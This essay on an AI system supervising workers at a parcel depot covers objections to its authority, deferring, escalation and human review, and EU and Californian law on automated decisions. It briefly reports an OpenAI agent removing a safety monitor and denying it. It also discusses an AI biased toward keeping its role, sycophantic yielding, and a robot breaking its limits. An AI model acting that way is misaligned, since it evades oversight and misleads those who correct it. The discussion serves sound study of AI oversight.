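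The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, and the decrees remain in force. JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026), whose title means "It is not an official but an AI platform", reports the reasons the court published on 9 November. The provisions addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would a law. The lawmakers also had no right to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they hadn't identified an infringement of one of their own constitutional powers.

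According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court also reasoned that it can review whether a particular office-holder is eligible for a post, but that this case did not concern an office-holder. The published reasons describe Diella as an AI platform, not an official or a constitutional body.

None of this makes Diella a lawful minister. The lawmakers lost because they were the wrong people bringing the wrong kind of case. The court left the decrees in force without ruling on the claim in the speech to parliament that Diella was constitutional, so the government can't fairly present the result as a finding that an AI may govern. In fact, the court stressed that the use of AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, responsibilities or accountability. It treated Diella as equipment.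 On that view, Diella has no authority of its own, and whatever is done through it remains the act of officials who must answer for it.

The principle matches the idea of borrowed authority, but it will protect Albanians only if officials themselves make the decisions that bear their names. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella decided anything, and one software specialist called it "just a chatbot". If Diella later ranks the bids for a public contract and an official approves the top one without reading the others, a human will still legally have awarded the contract. A losing bidder who resents being judged by a machine will then have a complaint that the ruling doesn't resolve, and a stronger claim to have been affected than the 39 lawmakers had.

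## Deferring to the person who objects

When the depot worker says she won't take orders from a machine, the AI could give way. That might mean leaving her at sorting for the afternoon or handing the whole depot back to a human dispatcher. The AI can do some of these things alone, but others need the company's agreement.

### Four ways of giving way

| Form of deferring | At the depot | Who can grant it |
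|---|---|---|
| Yielding on one decision | She stays at sorting this afternoon | The AI, if the company lets it make exceptions |
| Letting her adjust decisions | She chooses which half of the shift she spends unloading | The AI, case by case; the company, if she is to have a standing right |
| No longer directing her | The shift manager assigns her work | The company |
| Stepping down altogether | A human dispatcher replaces the AI | The company |

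The AI can leave the worker at sorting because it already decides who unloads, and a human dispatcher might have done the same to avoid an argument. It should record the exception and the reason, or the company will see only that she missed her turn to unload.

An AI that grants one exception shouldn't let it become permanent by default. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should not store a request made in one situation as a fixed preference unless the user asks them to. The same caution makes sense at the depot. A worker who refuses to unload on Tuesday hasn't asked to stop unloading for good, and her colleagues haven't agreed to cover for her.

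If the AI stops directing a worker who objects, someone else has to direct her. The AI can stop messaging her scanner, but it can't free the shift manager to plan her day, and if nobody directs her, she may get blamed for being in the wrong place. The AI can ask the company to have the manager direct her instead, and estimate how much of the manager's time that would take.

If the AI stepped down because one of the 200 workers objected, that worker would in effect have chosen a supervisor for the other 199. The AI would also be acting on its own view of how the depot should run, even though the company had given it the job. But if the company decides to remove it, the AI should make the handover easy, for example by passing on the record of whose turn it is to unload.

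The worker needs to know which of these she is getting. If the AI tells her "I won't give you orders again" without the company's agreement, it can't keep that promise, and she will trust the AI less when the next assignment arrives.

### Letting people adjust decisions

People are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) gave people nine facts about each of a set of real high-school students and asked them to predict how each student had ranked on a standardised maths test, from 0 to 100. Participants could base their cash bonus on their own predictions or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average.

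The first experiment had 288 participants. Only 32% of those who would have to accept the model's predictions unchanged chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. The participants with some control also earned more, because more of them relied on the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's predictions. Of those who could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. With a limit of 10, 5 or 2 points, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%, and the differences among these three could easily be due to chance. Those allowed two points changed the predictions by only 1.3 points on average. In a third experiment, people who could freely modify the model's predictions were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm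 for the next round.

This preference may have little to do with machines. In a supplementary experiment, people also preferred using another participant's predictions when they could modify them. Dietvorst and colleagues think this is because participants expected both the machine and the other participant to make mistakes.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova let 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. Being able to adjust the recommendations raised the share choosing the algorithm by only 7 percentage points. Participants were also less likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendations were worst, so the decisions became less accurate. The two experiments offered different alternatives to the algorithm, which may explain some of the gap in uptake. But the result suggests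 that an AI shouldn't count on workers to catch its worst assignments.

At the depot, the AI could let workers choose whether to unload before or after the break, or swap with a willing colleague. This might restore some of the autonomy that Schlund and Zitek's participants felt they lost under an AI. But the people in these forecasting experiments were choosing a tool to earn a bonus, and nobody was giving them orders. A worker who objects to the AI's authority may feel that they are still being ordered to unload, even if they can choose when.

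The finding that two points work about as well as ten could also tempt an employer to offer as little control as possible. The participants knew how little they could change, because they had to type out the rule before they started. A worker with a "request a change" button can't tell how often requests succeed unless the company publishes the figures. If they almost never succeed, the button may raise the AI's perceived legitimacy without raising its justified legitimacy. A company that takes the objection seriously would start from what workers have good reason to decide for themselves, rather than look for the smallest concession that keeps them quiet.

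### Reasons to give way

The worker may know something the AI doesn't. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI systems should be able to refuse human orders, as a guide dog refuses to step forward when a car is coming. At the depot the AI gives the orders, so the worker is the one who may need to refuse. If a worker won't go to the loading dock because she has seen ice on it, her refusal prevents an accident, and an AI that logs every refusal as misconduct will teach people to stop warning it. The worker in this case has no such warning to give, but the AI can't know that until it asks her.

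The AI should give way to a worker who objects, whether or not she knows best, on choices that Raz's independence condition leaves to her, such as whom she eats lunch with. Who unloads a lorry is not such a choice, because it also affects her colleagues.

Another reason to give way, at least once, is that a concession is easier to reverse. If leaving her at sorting turns out to be a mistake, some parcels go out late and the AI can send her to unload the next day. If it insists and she resigns, the company may not get her back. Giving way also gives the AI time to find out what she objects to. But exceptions become harder to reverse as they accumulate, because colleagues start to plan around them and withdrawing them then causes a new grievance.

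The most serious reason is the danger of an AI that clings to power. The depot's AI writes the records, sends the messages and knows which workers have complained. If it treated challenges to its role as obstacles, it could easily suppress them. This worry has some basis, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

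But this is mainly a reason for the AI to accept removal by those entitled to remove it. If it gave up its post whenever a worker shouted at it, the angriest person would decide, and nobody would control the AI, including the workforce. The company must be able to switch the AI off without its cooperation, and the AI must not try to dissuade the company by hiding complaints or exaggerating the disruption.

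### Reasons to refuse

Deferring to one person can hurt another. Suppose two people are unloading a heavy crate that needs three, and the AI has asked the worker to help. If it lets her stay at sorting because she resents taking orders from a machine, and sends nobody else, the two unloading the crate could hurt their backs.

Mirsky describes a five-step model for such conflicts, developed with Peter Stone. The system keeps track of its standing goals, works out what the person wants now, infers how they plan to get it, checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goals, and mediates if it does. It mediates by proposing another plan or asking for clarification, and overrides the person only as a last resort. In the case of the crate, the AI could ask for a volunteer and offer the worker a different job. If nobody volunteers, it should tell her that the other two can't lift the crate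 safely without her, and tell them not to try until help arrives. The AI can't physically override her, so if she kept refusing, the shift manager would have to deal with it.

Even if nobody gets hurt, excusing a worker who objects leaves more work for the others. Say the depot needs 60 of its 200 workers to unload on each shift. If the AI shares the job evenly, each person unloads on 30% of shifts. If it excuses 20 objectors, the other 180 unload on 33% of shifts, which they might not notice. If it excuses 80, the remaining 120 unload on half of their shifts. The AI can therefore excuse one worker and still be unable to offer everyone the same terms.

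An AI that gives way to whoever objects loudly will shift the heavy work onto those who didn't complain. A new recruit, or someone whose English is poor, may resent the AI just as much but be afraid to put her scanner down in front of everyone. Luna's leniency towards its late employee had the same flaw, because it gave nothing to those who turned up on time.

Some people will also object to gain an advantage. Once saying "I don't take orders from machines" gets someone out of unloading, workers with no view about AI have a reason to say it too. The AI can't reliably tell who is sincere, and questioning people's motives would insult those who are.

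A better approach is to give objectors the human supervisor they say they want, but not a lighter workload. The company could let the shift manager assign work to anyone who objects to the AI, under the same rule about taking turns. This would satisfy the depot worker, who did the same job without complaint under a human dispatcher, but it would not help someone who only wanted to avoid the lorries. The manager would have to decide the assignments, because just reading out the AI's orders would leave her under the authority she objects to.

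This would take some of the manager's time, and it might take too much if half the workforce asked for it. But the company would then learn from the number of requests that the objection is common, which it wouldn't learn if the AI made private deals with individuals.

### Deferring and sycophancy

The AI can let the worker have her way and still tell her the truth. It can leave her at sorting and say that the move was fair, that it was her turn, and that someone else is now doing the job. A sycophantic AI, one that tells people what they want to hear, would try to calm her anger by agreeing that it had treated her unfairly. Its records would then be wrong too, and the company would read that a fair assignment was unfair.

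Language models tend to give in when someone objects. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The models gave in 58.2% of the time. In 43.5% of cases they switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in 14.7% they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Challenges that cited a supposed source were the most likely to make a model abandon a right answer. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are out of date, but they suggest that an AI supervisor might yield more readily to a worker who invents a clause in the safety manual than to one who honestly says she is fed up.

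People also like being agreed with, so a worker's satisfaction is a poor check on whether the AI handled her objection well. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic responses about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but still rated those responses as better. An AI that agrees with each worker in a quarrel could leave both of them happy with it but angrier with each other.

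Rules against sycophancy don't reliably prevent it. OpenAI's guidelines already prohibited it when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, according to *SpecEval* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophanty and annoying", and Mirsky notes that the company then added tests for sycophancy to its quality checks. According to Constantin, the 2026 Spec still tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear.

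The depot company could run its own test by giving the AI the same objection once politely, once furiously and once with a false claim about the rules, then comparing what the AI does and records. Anger may be a reason to respond sooner or more gently, but it shouldn't change whose turn it was. The company should also test how the AI talks to managers, because an AI that agrees with the worker that she has a point, and then agrees with her manager that she is just being difficult, is flattering both of them.

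### Whom the AI answers to

If the worker tells the AI to stop directing her and the company tells it to carry on, the AI should follow the company's decision about who directs her, because the company set up the arrangement, can end it and is accountable for it.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends a similar order of priority. Models follow a chain of command, a ranking of whose instructions prevail, even when some people disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Similarly, if a workplace AI took whichever side it favoured in each dispute, its developer would influence labour relations at every firm that used the model.

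The AI also shouldn't avoid following the company's instruction by deciding that the company doesn't really mean it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences that people have overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. OpenAI applies this to instructions from developers as well as users. The depot's AI could tell the company that it may lose an experienced worker over one afternoon's unloading, and ask whether to make an exception. It could not excuse her indefinitely by assuming that a sensible company would agree, or keep giving her orders by assuming that she will come to accept its authority.

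The AI should follow the company's decision about who directs a worker, but it shouldn't help the company act against her. Suppose a manager tells the AI to give extra unloading to anyone who objects to its authority. That would be wrong, so the AI should refuse, tell the manager that it has refused, and keep the unloading turns as they were. It shouldn't also rearrange the rota in the objectors' favour to make up for the manager's intentions, because nobody gave it the power to do that.

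### The developers' rules

AI developers have written rules for their models that cover parts of this. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October revision, organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

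OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft largely agree on human oversight. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI requires its models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to make their actions easy to follow, and to flag any disagreement with a decision. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight, though Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would. Microsoft's draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and requires models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under any of these policies, an AI supervisor would have to accept the company's decision to remove it.

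Microsoft's draft tells a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, and the Spec tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. Both are stricter than Mirsky, who imagines a warehouse robot breaking through the fence around its work area to carry explosives away from a fire. The robot might save lives, but a company that lets an AI break its limits for a good enough reason has to trust the AI to judge which reasons are good enough. That seems like too much trust to place in an AI in charge of people.

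The rules differ more in how they protect the people a model deals with. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes operators, the businesses that build on Claude, from users, the people who talk to it. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It should also be considerate and honest towards people whose instructions it doesn't follow, such as the other side in a negotiation, though it doesn't represent them.

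OpenAI's protections come partly from the value it calls care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also sets firm limits. It begins with "red-line principles" on human safety and human rights, which rule out using its models for mass manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the new version.

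None of this fits the depot worker very well. She looks like a user because she types into the scanner. But according to Newsroom America, the Spec has users direct the model's work within limits set by OpenAI and the developer, and she takes direction from the model. Anthropic's constitution defines users as people whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and the company running the depot may have told the AI to give hers very little. Yet she isn't a bystander or the other side in a negotiation either, because she has to do what the AI tells her.

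Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects to the "user level", where a user can explicitly override it. If the worker counts as a user, she could in principle tell the AI to disregard how her exemption affects her colleagues, although other parts of the Spec would still protect them. If she counts only as someone affected, she doesn't have a user's standing when the AI has the most power over her.

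Anthropic's constitution comes closest to addressing an AI supervisor. It asks Claude to use its power with restraint, refuse power it shouldn't have, and cooperate with ways of holding it accountable and revoking that power. This is good general guidance for an AI in charge of a depot, but it doesn't settle what a single worker may demand. Microsoft's emphasis on human control leaves a similar question open, because the worker and the shift manager are both human and may want opposite things.

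A company that appoints an AI supervisor therefore has to fill the gap itself. It could instruct the AI that workers are neither its users nor outsiders, list the concessions it may make to them, and forbid it to penalise anyone for objecting. The company should still check whether the AI follows these instructions, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Spec, as KIberblick reports.

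### When there is no time to object

In some emergencies, people have agreed to obey a machine over a human. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only air traffic controller on duty for the area, who was covering two workstations, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision warning system in their cockpit told them to climb. The cargo plane's system told its crew to descend, and they did. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

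The system, TCAS, exchanges signals between two aircraft so that it directs one to climb and the other to descend. That works only if both crews follow it. The controller couldn't see its instructions, so his own, which would have been sensible by itself, cancelled them out. German investigators later found that the rules for pilots in such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, made clear that pilots must follow the system's instruction at once, even if a controller's contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

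Pilots accept this order of priority for reasons that mostly don't carry over to the depot's AI. People agreed on it in advance, after an accident had shown the danger of leaving it unsettled. The task is also very narrow. TCAS gives pilots instructions on how to climb, descend or level off for less than a minute, and the controller takes charge again once the crew reports that the danger has passed. Engineers also know a good deal about its limits. For example, it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it doesn't instruct pilots to descend when they are close to the ground. Airlines can train crews for those limits. Nobody has a comparable list of limits for a language model that runs a rota and can forget its own handbook or give in to an invented citation.

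The depot could still give its AI a similar priority for a few events. Suppose the smoke detectors go off in the loading bay and the AI orders everyone out. If the worker answers that she doesn't take orders from machines, the AI should repeat the warning, sound the alarm and alert the shift manager and the fire warden, without withdrawing the order or discussing it with her. People should leave even if the manager tells them to stay and finish the lorry, as long as the company has made that rule beforehand and everyone has practised it.

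The company should draw up the list of emergencies with the workers, and the AI should have no power to add to it. Otherwise a late lorry may come to count as an emergency. When the alarm is over, the AI's priority ends, and the worker can object to its authority as before. Even if the AI was right to order her out because there really was a fire, that gives it no better claim to decide who unloads tomorrow.

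## Escalating the matter to a human

When there is no emergency, the depot's AI can escalate the matter to a human who can change the outcome, instead of giving way or insisting that the worker move to unloading. Forwarding her words to an inbox that nobody reads isn't escalation, and neither is putting her through to someone who can only repeat the AI's decision.

### Fresh decision, review and takeover

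Suppose the complaint reaches the shift manager. He can decide the assignment afresh based on the lorries, the rota and the worker's circumstances, ideally before he learns what the AI chose. He can review the AI's decision and ask whether it was wrong enough to change. Or he can take over from the AI and direct her himself from now on.

A manager can reach a different result when he reviews an assignment than when he decides it afresh, because many assignments are acceptable without being the one he would have picked. If he were reviewing a worker's move from sorting to unloading, he would let it stand because nothing is wrong with it. But he might keep her at sorting if the decision were his to make afresh, because she is the fastest sorter on the shift.

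A review is usually enough for someone who objects to a decision. If the AI has miscounted a worker's turns, the manager can check the rota and correct it. But a review won't help the worker who put down her scanner. The move was fair, so the manager will confirm it and her order will stand. A fresh decision by the manager would give her an order from a human, and she has always accepted those, but the AI would be directing her again with the scanner's next message. Only a takeover by a human would change who directs her, and the company has to agree to that.

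An AI that sends every complaint to review will therefore handle hers efficiently but miss its point. When it escalates the complaint, it should tell the manager what kind of objection she made, in her own words if possible.

### Judging a challenge to one's own authority

Lawyers have an old maxim that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. If a worker complains that an AI shouldn't be in charge of her and the AI rules on the complaint, it is deciding whether to keep its own position, using evidence that it mostly wrote itself.

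An AI can be biased towards keeping its role even if it has none of the self-interest that the maxim guards against. It draws no salary and may not care whether it stays. But if the company trained it to get parcels out quickly, and parcels go out faster when it does the assigning, it will tend to conclude that it should go on assigning. The worker cannot check whether it has this bias, so even an impartial ruling from it would give her little reason to accept the result.

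A simpler argument for escalating doesn't depend on bias. Only the company can end the AI's authority over her, so the AI can't grant her complaint, and if it rejected the complaint, it would be deciding a question that belongs to the company.

The maxim has less force when someone objects to a single decision. Human managers often reconsider their own decisions, and few people think this improper. If a worker tells the AI that it has sent her to a lorry that left ten minutes ago, it should correct the assignment at once rather than make her wait for a human.

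But an AI that reconsiders a decision using the same data will often repeat its mistake, and such mistakes can be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. So the AI can reasonably be the first to review a complaint about a decision, as long as the worker can appeal to a human if its answer doesn't satisfy her. It should forward a complaint about its authority to a human without ruling on it.

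The maxim also applies to some of the humans. The director who bought the system has a reputation to protect, and may find it as hard as any AI to admit the purchase was a mistake. The shift manager has less at stake and can fairly judge who should unload, but he probably can't change the AI's role. A complaint about that role should go to someone who can change it and who didn't choose the AI. If a small firm has nobody like that, the worker has good reason to want someone from outside the firm present.

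### What makes a review real

A reviewer needs the power to overturn the decision. Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") that European data protection guidance requires human involvement in an automated decision to be more than symbolic, and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change it. Formal power isn't enough if it is burdensome to use. If the shift manager has to justify to head office every assignment he overturns, but none that he confirms, he will soon confirm nearly all of them.

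The person reviewing the matter also needs time. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through (quoted in Hindi 2025, *Green*).

The manager needs more than the AI's own summary. If he receives only a note reading "refused a fair assignment, turn confirmed", he has no basis for disagreeing. He needs the rota itself, the worker's words as she typed or spoke them, and a chance to talk to her. In the Andon Market dismissal, a researcher could correct Luna's first proposal only because the researcher knew about earlier warnings that Luna had overlooked.

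Finally, the reviewer must be independent enough to disagree. His bonus shouldn't depend on how rarely he interrupts the AI. He should also form his own view before he sees the AI's reasons, because it is hard to judge a case afresh after reading a fluent explanation of the answer.

A company can't tell from the results alone whether its reviewers meet these conditions. If a manager confirms every contested assignment in a month, either the AI made no mistakes or he isn't looking for them. The company can find out by adding invented cases with obvious errors to his queue and counting how many he catches.

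### How well people review machines

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. It also argued that the policies do harm, because they make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green proposed that an agency should have to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. Under his proposal, the public could then review and reject the agency's justification.

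Green wrote before language models were giving people orders, but later experiments support his doubts. Wilson and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of job, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI was biased, they followed it whichever group it favoured, choosing that group's candidates up to 90% of the time when the bias was strong.

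The participants in that experiment heard nobody argue the other side, but a reviewer at the depot can hear from a worker who thinks the AI is wrong. If he talks to her, he should be less likely to follow the AI without thinking.

Reviewers who do overrule a machine often make things worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm would have, and most of them did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have relied more on relevant information it lacked and overreacted less to dramatic events. Sele and Chugunova's experiment suggested that people also don't reliably step in when the machine performs worst.

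This evidence is a reason to choose reviewers carefully and tell them things the AI doesn't know, but it is only a weak reason against letting a human take over. A worker who asks for a human manager isn't claiming that he will assign her more accurately. If he sometimes sends her to a slightly less useful place, the depot loses a few minutes, but she gets the supervisor she asked for.

### Who takes the blame

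A human reviewer can also end up shielding the company from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so, and much of the blame went to the pilots.

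The shift manager could be in a similar position. Suppose he has a few minutes to look at a contested assignment, sees nothing wrong and confirms it, and the worker then injures her shoulder. His name is on the decision, though he didn't choose the AI, set its targets or decide how many complaints he had to handle that day.

The worker loses out too. If her complaint is that the AI can't answer for its orders, the company may give her a manager's name and consider the matter closed. She then has someone to blame, but he can't do much about what went wrong. The people who set the AI's goals should answer for them, and the manager only for what he had the time and power to change.

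### What review costs at the depot

Say each of the 200 workers receives 40 assignments a day, counting every change of lorry or belt. That makes 8,000 decisions. If workers contest 1% of them, the manager gets 80 complaints, and at 20 minutes each they take

80 × 20 minutes = 1,600 minutes, or about 27 hours.

The depot would need more than three full-time reviewers, and probably four to allow for breaks and writing up findings. The 1% is a guess, and the number of reviewers needed rises in proportion to it. At 3%, the depot would need ten even if they never paused.

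Human review may also be too slow for the pace of the work. If a worker gets 40 assignments in an eight-hour shift, one comes every 12 minutes, so a 20-minute review ends after the assignment it concerns. For most complaints, the review can still usefully correct the record of whose turn it was, or the rule that produced the mistake. The company also has to say what happens in the meantime. It seems fair to ask the worker to do the job while she waits, unless she says it would be dangerous or would aggravate an injury. In those cases, the AI should hold the order until a human has looked at it.

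Sorting complaints by how much attention they need makes the workload manageable. If 60 of the 80 complaints depend on a fact that someone can look up in three minutes, such as whether a lorry had already left, only the other 20 need a full review.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Reviewers' time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of every complaint | 80 × 20 minutes | 26.7 hours |
| Triage | 60 × 3 minutes + 20 × 20 minutes | 9.7 hours |
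| Triage, plus full review of 6 of the 60 quick cases as a check | As above + 6 × 20 minutes | 11.7 hours |

Triage cuts the work by almost two thirds, but if the AI does the sorting, it decides which challenges to its own decisions get a hearing, so it is again judging its own case. Even honest sorting produces errors. If 5% of the quick cases deserved a full review, three workers a day would get the wrong treatment, or about 750 in a year of 250 working days. The daily sample in the table wouldn't catch most of these errors, but it would show the company roughly how common they are.

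An objection to the AI's authority is especially easy to missort. The depot worker's complaint looks like the simplest case of the day, a question of whether it was her turn to unload. It was, so the case is closed in three minutes, and nobody has addressed her objection to taking orders from the AI. Any complaint of this kind should therefore go straight to a human without being sorted, and a worker who thinks her complaint has been missorted should be able to move it.

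For someone like her, takeover also requires much less time than review. If she contested all 40 of the AI's orders in a day, reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take more than 13 hours. If the shift manager assigned her work himself, at 30 seconds per assignment, it would take him 20 minutes. He could direct 20 such workers in just under seven hours. That is most of a working day, so the company would probably have to hire a dispatcher, but one would be enough.

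### The drivers who took Uber and Ola to court

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on decisions by machines. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

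Drivers from London tested this law against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, whose European businesses were in the Netherlands. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, so no machine had decided alone. The district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It concluded that the human reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, the London barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers' side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples of the Kraków team basing a decision on a conversation with a suspended driver.

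The court also had to decide which decisions matter enough for Article 22 to apply. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that in the district court, the drivers failed to show that Uber's matching of drivers to passengers affected them significantly. On appeal, however, the decisions that met the test included assigning rides, pricing, driver ratings, fraud scores and deactivations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*.

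An AI that assigns work can therefore fall under Article 22, but the depot's AI might not. A driver's pay for the day depends on the rides she is assigned, whereas the depot worker earns the same whether she sorts or unloads. Moving the depot worker for one afternoon would probably not count as significant, but years of extra unloading that wore out her shoulder might.

Most of the drivers won the information they had asked for. Metikoš explains that Uber and Ola had to disclose which factors their systems considered and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies could not use trade secrets to withhold everything. The court refused one driver's request, and it limited the right to such an explanation to fully automated decisions. Metikoš regrets that limit because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision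 that a human formally makes.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since narrowed that gap. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may therefore apply to an employer who signs whatever dismissals an AI recommends.

In October 2023, the Amsterdam district court found that Uber still hadn't given two of the drivers what the appeal court had ordered. The penalties came to €584,000, according to the drivers' union in ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a separate complaint, which a French human rights group had brought in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that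 Uber had deactivated drivers over suspected fraud and low customer ratings with no human involvement. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026).

### Newer laws

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who get work through an app. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that under the directive only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss such a worker, and that platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can contest significant decisions and have a human review them. The directive also protects the independence that reviewers need. Platforms must give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override decisions, and may not dismiss or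 discipline them for doing so.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly done so. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted eight countries that had not even published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. The delay matters because a directive mostly binds governments, so a courier in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a private company until Germany has passed its own law.

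The EU's AI Act treats many workplace systems as high-risk, including those that decide on dismissals, evaluate performance, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. An employer that uses one must assign competent, trained people with real authority to oversee it, and they must be able to disregard its output or stop it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. The depot's AI might not be high-risk if it only applies a rule about taking turns, but it probably would be if it began to use people's scanning speeds to decide where to send them.

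California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a first attempt at such a law, SB 7, in October 2025. According to HR Dive, the bill would have required employers to notify workers in advance about automated decision systems, and Newsom objected that this would cover even harmless tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower successor, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to rely solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. According to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), if an employer relies "primarily" on AI, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations or personnel files. The employee must receive written notice, a description of the data used, and the name of a person who can explain more.

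CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. From then on, reading only the AI's summary will be illegal as well as a poor way to review a decision. The requirement could be awkward for a business like Andon Market, where the AI manager keeps most of the records a reviewer would use to check its recommendation.

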